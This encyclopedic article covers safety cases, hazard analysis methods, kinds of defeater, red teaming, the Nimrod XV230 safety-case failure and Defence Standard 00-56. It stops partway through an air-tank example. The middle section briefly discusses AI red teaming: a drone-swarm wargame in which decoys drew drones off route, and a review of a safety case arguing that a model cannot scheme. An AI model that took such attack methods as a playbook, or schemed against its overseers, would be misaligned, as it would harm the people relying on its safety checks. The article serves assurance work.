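# Red teaming and adversarial review in the safety assessment of engineered systems

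## Safety cases, hazard analysis and the role of a red team

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms, and regulators often want to see one before they let a system operate. A red team is a group of people appointed to look for what is wrong with a system, or with the argument that it is safe. The name comes from military war games. Most people now encounter the term in computer security and artificial intelligence (AI), but organizations in spaceflight and the oil industry, as well as nuclear weapons laboratories, have also appointed critics.

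Safety cases developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). They were meant to make whoever runs a dangerous plant argue explicitly that it is safe.

### A safety case for an air tank

An invented example is a steel tank that holds compressed air in a workshop. A compressor fills the tank, and a pressure switch stops the compressor at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. If the switch fails and the pressure reaches 11 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and lets air out. A hand-operated shut-off valve between the tank and the relief valve lets a fitter remove the relief valve for its yearly test without emptying the tank.

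A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The obvious hazard here is too much pressure, and a short safety case might deal with it like this.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tank is acceptably safe for storing air at up to 10 bar in this workshop. |
| Claim A | The tank will not burst at 12 bar or below. |
| Evidence for A | The maker filled the tank with water and held it at 15 bar without damage. |
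| Claim B | The pressure will not pass 12 bar. |
| Evidence for B | On a test bench the relief valve opened at 11 bar ten times out of ten, and released air faster than the compressor supplies it. |
| Assumptions | The shut-off valve is open whenever the compressor runs. The steel has not thinned since the water test. |
| Norms | A water test at 1.5 times the working pressure is enough. A relief valve needs a test once a year. |

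A claim is a statement presented as true that needs support. An assumption is a statement accepted as true without being shown. A norm is a rule, standard or accepted practice that sets what counts as safe enough or as sufficient evidence. Norms are easy to overlook because they look like facts. For example, a safety factor of 1.5 for a steel structure is a value that people chose, and the properties of steel alone don't determine it.

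Counter-evidence is evidence that could weaken or overturn a claim: say, a fitter's note from last March that the shut-off valve was closed when he arrived. There may also be an information gap, something relevant to safety that the assessors do not know, such as how often fitters leave that valve shut. (Safety-case authors speak of an "assurance deficit" when such a gap prevents full confidence in a claim.)

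Hawkins works through the example of an infusion pump that gives patients insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and nearly every word of it needs defining. "The pump" means the device in the design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A critic can challenge each definition. The factory may build something slightly different from the design, and hospital staff may not follow the guide. In Hawkins's example, a report then describes allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the makers' list.

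### Four ways to search for hazards

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards and their causes, and a safety case will contain no claim about a hazard that the search missed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, think safety engineering mostly fails at this early stage. They report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the finished system against its specification. They attribute all the failures to an earlier step, where engineers confirm that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and sometimes to the hazard analysis behind it. This claim is sweeping, and presumably covers only failures of engineered systems, since weather and pilot error also cause accidents.

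In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. The relief valve can stick shut or leak, for example, and the pressure switch can fail to stop the compressor. Ericson (1999) describes FMEA as a bottom-up analysis that follows a single thread. Considered separately, a stuck switch looks tolerable because the relief valve will open, and a stuck relief valve looks tolerable because the switch will stop the compressor. The analyst also takes the parts list as given, so the analysis leaves out the shut-off valve if the drawing does. Even if the valve is listed, the analysis can miss the possibility that somebody has closed it, because a closed valve has not failed.

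Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one unwanted "top event", here "the pressure passes 12 bar", and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reference page *Fault tree* includes operators' actions as well as equipment in its definition. The analyst continues down to the level where failure rates are available. Suppose the switch sticks once in ten years and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The top event requires both failures, so it occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. Now suppose the shut-off valve is closed 5 per cent of the time. The relief path then fails about 6 times in a hundred, and the same arithmetic gives roughly once in 170 years.

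The analyst chooses the top event. Ericson stresses that a fault tree includes only the failures that contribute to that event, so this tree leaves out a tank that rusts through and bursts at 9 bar. Ericson also considers it a misconception to call the method a hazard analysis, because it works deductively, from an event back to its root causes. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and began to use fault trees more only afterwards, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

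A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is usually a long series of meetings in which people who know the plant go through the drawing section by section. They state what the designer intended for each section and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "as well as". For the pipe into the tank, the intention is "clean, dry air at up to 10 bar". "More pressure" leads them to the stuck switch. "As well as air" leads them to water, which rusts the steel from inside and may make the assumption that it has not thinned false. Because the team takes the design intent as given and looks for departures from it, they may miss a hazard in the intended design, such as a relief valve meant to vent at head height beside the door.

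*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives working instructions for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards to prevent, draw who or what controls what, find the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. The search covers software, human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements as well as broken parts. In the tank example, the fitter might unsafely return the tank to service with the shut-off valve closed because the handle lies along the pipe, which means "open" on most valves but "shut" on this one. Every part works, and the fitter has acted sensibly on a false belief. The analysis depends on the analysts' model of control. If an outside contractor does the yearly test but is missing from that model, the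 analysts won't consider what the contractor might do.

Researchers have run experiments to measure how many hazards a hazard analysis misses. But even if the list of hazards were perfect, the safety argument based on it could still be wrong.

### Three ways to attack an argument

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from one to the other. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say that defeaters are to arguments what hazards are to systems. A defeater can begin as a vague doubt that one person attaches to part of the safety case and another then investigates. If the doubt proves justified, the people writing the case must change it, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept. If not, they can keep the doubt on record for the next person who has the same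 worry.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) classifies defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken) makes the same division in formal logic, distinguishing attacks on a conclusion, a premise and an inference.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the workshop's pressure log shows 13 bar one afternoon in June, claim B is wrong, however good the bench test was.

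An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unsound. For example, the gauge on the test bench might read 2 bar low, so that the valve recorded as opening at 11 bar actually opened at 13. Claim B might still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

An undercutting defeater undermines the inference from evidence to claim without disputing the evidence. The relief valve opened at 11 bar in all ten bench tests, but on the tank it sits above a shut-off valve that somebody may have closed. The pressure can therefore pass 12 bar even if every figure in the test report is right. A reviewer who checks the report line by line will not find this problem, because the bench tests did not include the shut-off valve.

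In Goodenough's software example, the claim is that a program is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is a clean report from static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for errors without running it. The report is unsound if the tool cannot detect some of the errors, if a reviewer dismissed a real one, or if the tool checked only part of the code. Even if the report is sound, the program can still fail because of bad timing, a confusing user interface or a wrong specification, which static analysis cannot find.

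Defeaters vary a good deal in quality. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) note in *Defeater Cards* that several published ones amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They also give one that is better because it identifies something to measure: a small drone can fly safely in the current wind unless there is wind shear or turbulence higher up.

Goodenough lists several honest responses to counter-evidence. The owner of the tank could fix the system by locking the shut-off valve open, restrict the claim to days when a fitter has checked the valve, show that the note from March concerned a different tank, or keep the claim and admit to less confidence in it.

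### Attacking the system and challenging the argument

Red teaming can mean imitating an adversary or, more broadly, examining a plan or system critically. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams play the attacker against classified systems. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in a plan. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines red teaming by its imitation of an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues prefer the broader sense, a critical thinking exercise that can start before anyone has built anything.

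A red team that attacks the tank tries to get its pressure past 12 bar by jamming the switch, closing valves or connecting a bigger compressor. If the team succeeds, claim B is false, whatever the written argument for it. If the team fails, claim B could still be false. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI, where a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, particularly if it had little time or access.

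A red team that challenges the argument may never touch the tank. Its members read the case and ask what supports the top claim, including who checked that the shut-off valve stays open and why one test a year is enough. They can question whether a norm is a good one, which no attack on the tank will settle, but reading will not show them that the handle lies the wrong way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) outlines a review of this kind, in which each member first reads the case alone to avoid groupthink, and some may later build counter-cases.

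In AI, red teaming usually means attacking, and critics argue that the target has become too narrow. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The product around it adds ordinary software, sensors, tools and human operators. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams look for flaws in the model and overlook what emerges when people and other software interact with it. Sinha and colleagues write that AI systems "must be red-teamed as systems, not as AI models," since real attackers target the weakest part and components that are safe individually can combine into an unsafe system. The tank, the relief valve and the shut-off valve, for example, would each pass inspection. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a stronger objection, that red teaming cannot properly assess harms that arise once people use AI in social settings.

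A wargame described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) provides some evidence for the complaint. A blue team defended a design for a drone swarm that guards a base, and a red team attacked it. Both teams used forms of STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. The red team identified a hazard that the blue team had missed, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. It also proposed 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one of the successful attacks, the attackers create something ambiguous, which the drones leave their route to investigate, and then come in elsewhere. This doesn't require fooling the AI model, so a red team confined to the image-recognition model would have had no reason to consider it. Still, this was one exercise, and success in a wargame is weaker evidence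 than success against flying drones.

Sinha and colleagues reject the view, held by some, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that its red teams should concentrate on problems peculiar to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call red teaming a weak form of assurance, but they accept that the developer of a general-purpose model typically does not know where others will deploy it. Hazards depend on where the model is deployed, so much of the hazard analysis falls to whoever builds the application. That seems right, but it does not excuse a model developer from doing this analysis when it also sells the finished product.

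*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) extends red teaming beyond the AI agents themselves to the rule that sets the consequences for agents working together. The results go into a safety case with its own list of defeaters, and the procedure approves a rule only if the measured rates of collapse and exploitation stay below stated limits. Those limits are norms that somebody has to choose. Any change to the model, its prompt, the resources or the rule requires running the tests again.

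### Why authors look for support, and who else checks

The people who write a safety case have usually helped to build the system, or work for the company that did. They start from the claim that "the system is acceptably safe" and look for evidence to support it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for a conclusion one already holds and overlook evidence against it. Hawkins names Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, as the most prominent critic of safety cases on this ground. The problem is worse if the engineers write the case after they have finished the design, because every serious objection then means expensive rework and they are under pressure to show that the system is safe. This can happen without any dishonesty, since an engineer who already has ten good bench tests has no particular reason to read the fitters' notes.

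Hawkins's remedy is to have authors challenge their own case at each stage, while the design can still change, and then to bring in other people, who may know of counter-evidence from elsewhere or notice an unwritten assumption. Self-challenge lets authors choose which doubts to address, and Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record and answer the easy doubts and leave out the hard ones, so that the case looks stronger than it is.

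Most organisations already have several kinds of checker. In a design review, engineers check whether the design meets its requirements, such as whether the relief valve is big enough for the compressor. They tend to share the designers' training and take the requirements as settled. An auditor checks whether people followed the procedures, for example by asking for the certificate from the last yearly test, but can be satisfied with a tank whose procedures are wrong. A regulator is outside the company and can forbid it to use the tank, but often depends on documents the company submits.

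An internal red team, by contrast, can talk to the fitters, read drafts and try the handle early enough for its findings to change the design. Its task is to find what is wrong, whether or not a requirement or procedure mentions it. It usually cannot stop anything itself, so a manager has to act on what it finds, and this may be the same manager who promised a delivery date.

Whether such a team is independent depends on the definition used. Hawkins counts a review as independent if the reviewers took no active part in developing the case, so the developers' close colleagues can qualify. A stricter definition of independent challenge is formal questioning of a safety decision by competent people who did not help to make it and have no stake in it. This excludes colleagues whose bonuses depend on the delivery date, even if they meet Hawkins's definition.

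## Nimrod XV230: a safety case that missed a fire hazard

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost Nimrod XV230 over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod MR2 was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from an early jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, and XV230 had been the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the fleet eighteen months before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated at the Defence Secretary's request and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concludes in the executive summary that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss (reprinted in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

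### How the fire started

XV230 had just taken on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a Tristar tanker, according to the Defence Secretary's statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). About 90 seconds later, the crew got two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Haddon-Cave's speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), gives the rest of the timeline. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and within two minutes the camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning XV230 exploded at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not put the fire out because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

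That part was the starboard No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that should stay free of fuel. The cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines, ran through it. A branch of the duct supplied the Supplementary Cooling Pack (SCP), an extra air-conditioning unit. The pipes could reach 400 degrees.

In the sequence Haddon-Cave thinks most likely, the No. 1 tank overflowed during refuelling and fuel escaped through its blow-off valve, just forward of the dry bay. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, re-entered through joints and seals, and collected in the bay. There it touched an exposed part of the hot duct and caught fire.

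The RAF's Board of Inquiry had considered a leaking fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes, just as likely as an overflow. Haddon-Cave, who had later evidence, ranked the coupling second. Investigators could not settle the matter by examining the wreckage, because nearby enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage then disappeared.

If the fuel did come from an overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the UK's military air safety regulator, points out that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Haddon-Cave's description of the accident as "a pure technical failure" is therefore a little misleading. FMEA, which starts from the failures of individual parts, would have had trouble finding this hazard. Zonal hazard analysis is a better tool. ASEMS Online's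 *Zonal Hazard Analysis* explains that it looks for problems between systems whose only connection is that they are close together.

The hazard took about twenty years to build up. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added the SCP in about 1979. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the RAF first got refuelling equipment for its Nimrods in 1982, for the Falklands War. British Aerospace made the equipment permanent in about 1989.

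### What the safety case contained

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the excerpt from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, so it was examining design decisions made by its own predecessors, the Nimrod's original makers. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

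The duct fire was on the list of hazards as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had resolved it or given it a risk category. According to the executive summary, 40 per cent of hazards were open and 30 per cent were unclassified, many of them with only a vague note that somebody should do further work. The analysts missed altogether the route from the blow-off valve into the dry bay.

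The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Such a rating normally combines how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. A fire in flight would be severe, so the rating depended on its likelihood. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said the explosion had been graded "improbable" and that a higher likelihood grade would have led to further action.

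The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects this zone. | The zone had neither. |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for the extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
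| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million hours of flying, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The gap is smaller if the figure applied to each coupling separately, since an aircraft has many, but the regulator still judges the figure far too optimistic.

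A flight engineer could have corrected the statement about the duct, and a mechanic could have corrected the one about leaks, without any advanced method. But operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. The false statement about fire suppression was probably especially harmful because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire.

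### Thirty years of flying as evidence

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They accepted the top claim, that the aircraft was safe, before anyone had argued for it, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. In effect, they treated a long service record as sufficient evidence of safety without asking whether this record was good enough.

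The Nimrod's safety record was not perfect. The RAF had already lost Nimrods to bird strikes and a stall, and the crew of another, XW666, had ditched in the sea after failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire they could not put out. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence, because the aircraft had changed between entering service in 1969 and 2005. It had gained the SCP and permanent refuelling equipment, its parts had aged, and from the late 1990s the RAF used it much more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This is an undercutting defeater, because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, but much of that flying was without the combination that started the fire on XV230.

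Crews and engineers also had direct counter-evidence. They already knew from service that fuel could come out of the blow-off valve during refuelling and that fuel running along the fuselage could get back inside. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s and no longer alarmed people.

On 22 November 2004, a check after a flight showed that an SCP duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. A ministerial answer to Parliament, copied in a forum post by Da4orce (*Nimrod Information*), gives the cause as corrosion and lists a recommendation to replace the duct across the fleet. The inquiry's report, copied to the same forum by Tappers Dad (*Nimrod Information*), adds that this duct had no maintenance policy and no system to warn of hot-air leaks. Work on the safety case still had four months left, and Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Replacing the duct dealt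 with the corrosion, but the new duct would be just as hot and still near fuel.

A broader warning had come in 1998 from something close to a red team. Two senior RAF officers had asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety for a wide-ranging independent review of how the service kept its Nimrods airworthy. Chapter 13 of Haddon-Cave's report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, says the reviewers found too few people, declining experience, and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Notes of a meeting that September dismiss their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate disappeared in later reorganisations. Its review did not identify the duct, so acting on its findings might not have saved XV230, although more attentive managers might have tracked the leaks.

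### Why known gaps did not stop approval

Each open hazard was a recorded gap in information, and anyone who read the BAE Systems reports could have counted them. Haddon-Cave's explanation is largely that the people who approved the work did not read the reports properly. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the task was complete, and deliberately withheld the number of hazards that remained open and unclassified. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The team did not read the reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

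QinetiQ had access to the reports and attended the meetings. It never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of the reports, contrary to regulations and standards. QinetiQ had not written the safety case, so it would have met a loose definition of independence, but it tested none of the claims.

The project team was also under pressure to save money. The MOD's logistics organisation had a target to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. Baber told the review that he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed the tier of airworthiness oversight above him. Haddon-Cave accepts these circumstances as a partial explanation of the team's failures, but not as an excuse.

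### Replies to the review and what changed

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009) reports that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the mistakes on the day the review came out. BAE Systems seems to have disputed at least some of the criticism. A news report, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that it had been "a company in denial" throughout his review, though this is the description of a critic. The share of hazards left open is on record, but the finding that BAE Systems deliberately kept quiet about them is harder to prove because it concerns people's intentions.

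After the accident, the coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which does not require operators to remove every risk whatever the cost.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. One led to the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the people who operate and buy the aircraft. He wanted the MOD to write safety cases in-house, with input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "Risk Cases". They should be short, proportionate and easy to understand. He also asked for a "questioning culture", in which people routinely ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?", and in the 2013 speech he said he believed in having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room. (A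 duty to report counter-evidence, which Defence Standard 00-56 contains, serves a similar purpose on paper.)

The new name did not stick, and the regulator's manual still uses "safety case". The habits were also hard to change. According to the manual, safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim. *Nimrods had 'critical fault'*, a press report copied to a forum, says that MOD inspectors checking a later BAE Systems Nimrod found a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line. This is more encouraging, although the inspectors already knew where to look.

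### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself. She advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy, and then argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, as she summarised it in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014). She thinks people can nearly always construct an argument that a system is safe, whether or not it is, and she considers most of the published safety cases she has seen incorrect. She would instead make companies follow a prescribed process. Leveson argues that companies would then not select what to show the regulator, which would leave no room for bias.

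The Nimrod case supports her argument up to a point, since everyone involved started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies. But the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* overstates his view when it reports that he cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. He criticized a bad safety case and thought a good one would have saved the aircraft. Confirmation bias also does not explain QinetiQ's part, because its staff did not read the reports.

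Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, concede that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

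Others doubt that safety cases are any worse than prescriptive rules. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list post *NYTimes*, asked why confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem, does not badly affect the engineers who approve designs under the more prescriptive rules of US civil aviation. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, mentions companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and its author sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat them. The author does see a bias in one prescriptive standard, which lets engineers reuse old software as "proven in use" on weak evidence. This is very close to the mistake in the Nimrod safety case. These are practitioners' impressions, and nobody in the exchange offered measurements.

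Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and regulators tend to demand safety cases where accidents have already happened.

Her claim that a prescribed process avoids the bias seems too strong. Someone still has to judge how likely a leak is, and an engineer who already believes the aircraft is safe can write "improbable" on a compulsory form as easily as in a safety case. Her argument about selection is stronger, since a fixed list of required data would have made the leak records harder to leave out.

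Haddon-Cave thought a 2008 article on safety cases by Tim Kelly of the University of York should be compulsory reading. The Military Aviation Authority summarises Kelly as saying that industries recognise the skill needed to write a safety case but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one, and that the whole approach depends on somebody being able to challenge the case's claims and assumptions.

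## Defence Standard 00-56: recording counter-evidence and information gaps

Defence Standard 00-56 sets the safety duties that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes into its contracts. A supplier has to follow it only if the contract calls for it. It can cover a pump, a ship or a service such as air-to-air refuelling. Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (MOD, 2007), came out nine months after the loss of Nimrod XV230. Issue 8, which has the same title (MOD, 2023), is now in force.

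Under both issues, the supplier writes a safety management plan, keeps a hazard log and produces a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The evidence has to be diverse, so that one faulty test does not invalidate the whole argument. Neither issue prescribes a method, unlike earlier MOD safety standards. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes Issue 4 as a departure from those standards. (SoBP stands for "Standard of Best Practice".) Suppliers can choose how to show that a system is safe, but they also have to work out how much evidence is enough. Issue 4's only guidance is that the amount and quality should match the system's risk, complexity and unfamiliarity.

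### The wording on counter-evidence

Issue 4 consists of a mandatory Part 1 and a Part 2 of guidance. The word "counter-evidence" does not appear in Part 1. The closest requirement is that the supplier must analyse data from the system in use "in order to validate, and strengthen where appropriate, the argument and evidence". If some of the data might refute the safety case, the supplier must find out the true situation and, if the case is wrong, take action to keep the system safe. This duty begins only once the system is in use, and the clause seems to have been written in the expectation that the data would mostly support the safety case.

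Menon and colleagues quote a stronger passage from Issue 4, which says that people should challenge the evidence and arguments in the safety case throughout the life of the system "in an attempt to refute them". It describes counter-evidence as evidence "with the potential to undermine a previously accepted argument". The passage is not in Part 1, so it presumably comes from Part 2, which did not bind suppliers.

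Issue 8 moves the term "counter-evidence" into the mandatory requirements. The Ministry of Defence now defines it as evidence "that has the potential to refute specific safety claims". It can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or a change in the operating environment. The supplier "shall undertake systems engineering activities which are capable of detecting counter-evidence", and its safety case reports must direct readers to any that has been identified. If an autonomous system does something unexpected, the supplier should check whether the behaviour is part of the design or is counter-evidence.

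The duty is therefore firmer than in 2007, but it requires less. A test can be capable of detecting a fault even if nobody designed it to look for one, whereas trying to refute the safety case is close to what a red team does. The MOD and the supplier can also agree to remove a clause from a particular contract if the supplier shows that this will not harm safety or the evidence for it.

Issue 8 also covers missing evidence, which it calls "shortfalls". If there are any, the supplier's report must give reasons for operating the system anyway and ways to reduce the remaining risk. A supplier that cannot give a reason should raise the problem with the MOD.

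### The independent safety auditor

An independent safety auditor is a person or team from outside the supplier's organisation who examines its safety work. Besides ordinary auditing, the auditor judges whether the supplier's plan was suitable and its results are "correct, valid and fit for purpose", which makes the role more like a red team's. Menon and colleagues call this role independent safety adviser, and QinetiQ held it on the Nimrod.

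Under Issue 4, the MOD alone decided whether a project would have an auditor. Either the MOD or the supplier could employ the auditor, and the MOD could reject a supplier's choice without giving reasons. Under Issue 8, only the MOD appoints independent auditors. The supplier has its own auditor, who checks that the supplier is following its plan.

The auditor has become more independent but may have less access. Under Issue 4, an auditor employed by the MOD could enter any premises and read any records of the supplier and its subcontractors that the MOD thought necessary. Under Issue 8, the auditor gets "reasonable access to the information set", meaning the supplier's safety-related records of design and analysis. These records contain much more than the safety case and must be full enough for someone to repeat the analysis, so an auditor may find things in them that the safety case omits.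 However, unless the contract grants more access, the auditor is limited to reviewing records.

The auditor also has no power to stop a project. Issue 4 required the supplier to correct any non-conformity that an audit found. Issue 8 requires the supplier to correct "agreed" non-conformities, and the supplier settles the remedy with the MOD through a safety committee. Menon and colleagues think experts such as the auditor can judge whether evidence is technically sufficient, but they leave managers to decide whether to accept the safety argument.

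### Judging whether evidence is sufficient

The freedom that Issue 4 gave suppliers caused problems with software. According to Menon and colleagues, the MOD's Chinook Mark 3 project team had difficulty determining whether the helicopter's engine-control and cockpit-display software was safe. The MOD commissioned guidance, which appeared as the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* (2009). Menon, Hawkins and McDermid also published a framework for assessing evidence and claims in their conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009).

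Hawkins explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, so evidence can make a claim probable but never certain. The York researchers therefore ask how much "assurance" a claim has, meaning how much confidence in its truth is justified. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, add that people can judge evidence sufficient only for a specific, explicit claim. For example, a thousand clean tests of a program's arithmetic may be enough to support a claim about its arithmetic but provide no evidence about its speed.

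Under the York guidance, evidence must support the claim and be trustworthy, varied and relevant to the system. Reviewers must also be able to see how the supplier gathered it. Information gaps that reduce confidence in a claim are called assurance deficits. Menon and colleagues consider them almost inevitable, because nobody can know everything relevant to a system's safety. They care most about whether the supplier can justify the deficits that remain.

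The people who write a safety case look for deficits by going through the argument as they build it and asking at each step what information they might be losing. For a claim, they ask what its wording leaves out. For a statement of context, such as "one operator is always present", they ask how they know it is true. For a piece of evidence, they ask how the result could look good even if the claim were false. For instance, testers may have run the wrong version of a program, or the tool that marks the results may be faulty.

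The authors then judge how much each deficit matters. They consider how important the claim is to the whole argument, and how much the missing information could change their confidence in it. If a component does most of the work of preventing an accident, claims about it need the most support. The guidance sorts deficits into three bands:

- An *intolerable* deficit could do so much damage to the argument that nothing justifies leaving it open.
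- A *tolerable* deficit may stay open only if closing it would cost out of proportion to the benefit.
- A *broadly acceptable* deficit has a negligible effect and needs no further work.

Menon and colleagues borrowed these bands from the rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, and they call their version "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". It is difficult to apply because a supplier can usually estimate what a test would cost but not its benefit, which depends on what the test would find. The researchers suggest looking at counter-evidence from similar projects, and they think a qualitative judgement will often be more useful than a formal cost-benefit calculation. This makes it easy for a supplier who is short of money to call a deficit tolerable, so it is important that Menon and colleagues also require a written justification, which others can challenge.

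### A gap register for the air tank

Suppose the workshop in the earlier example replaces its air tank's pressure switch with an electronic controller. A sensor sends it pressure readings, and its software is meant to stop the compressor at 10 bar. The relief valve that opens at 11 bar stays in place. The safety case now includes the claim "The software will keep the pressure from passing 10.5 bar." The evidence for this claim is a set of 500 tests by the supplier. In each test, simulated readings climbed to 10 bar and the software sent the stop signal.

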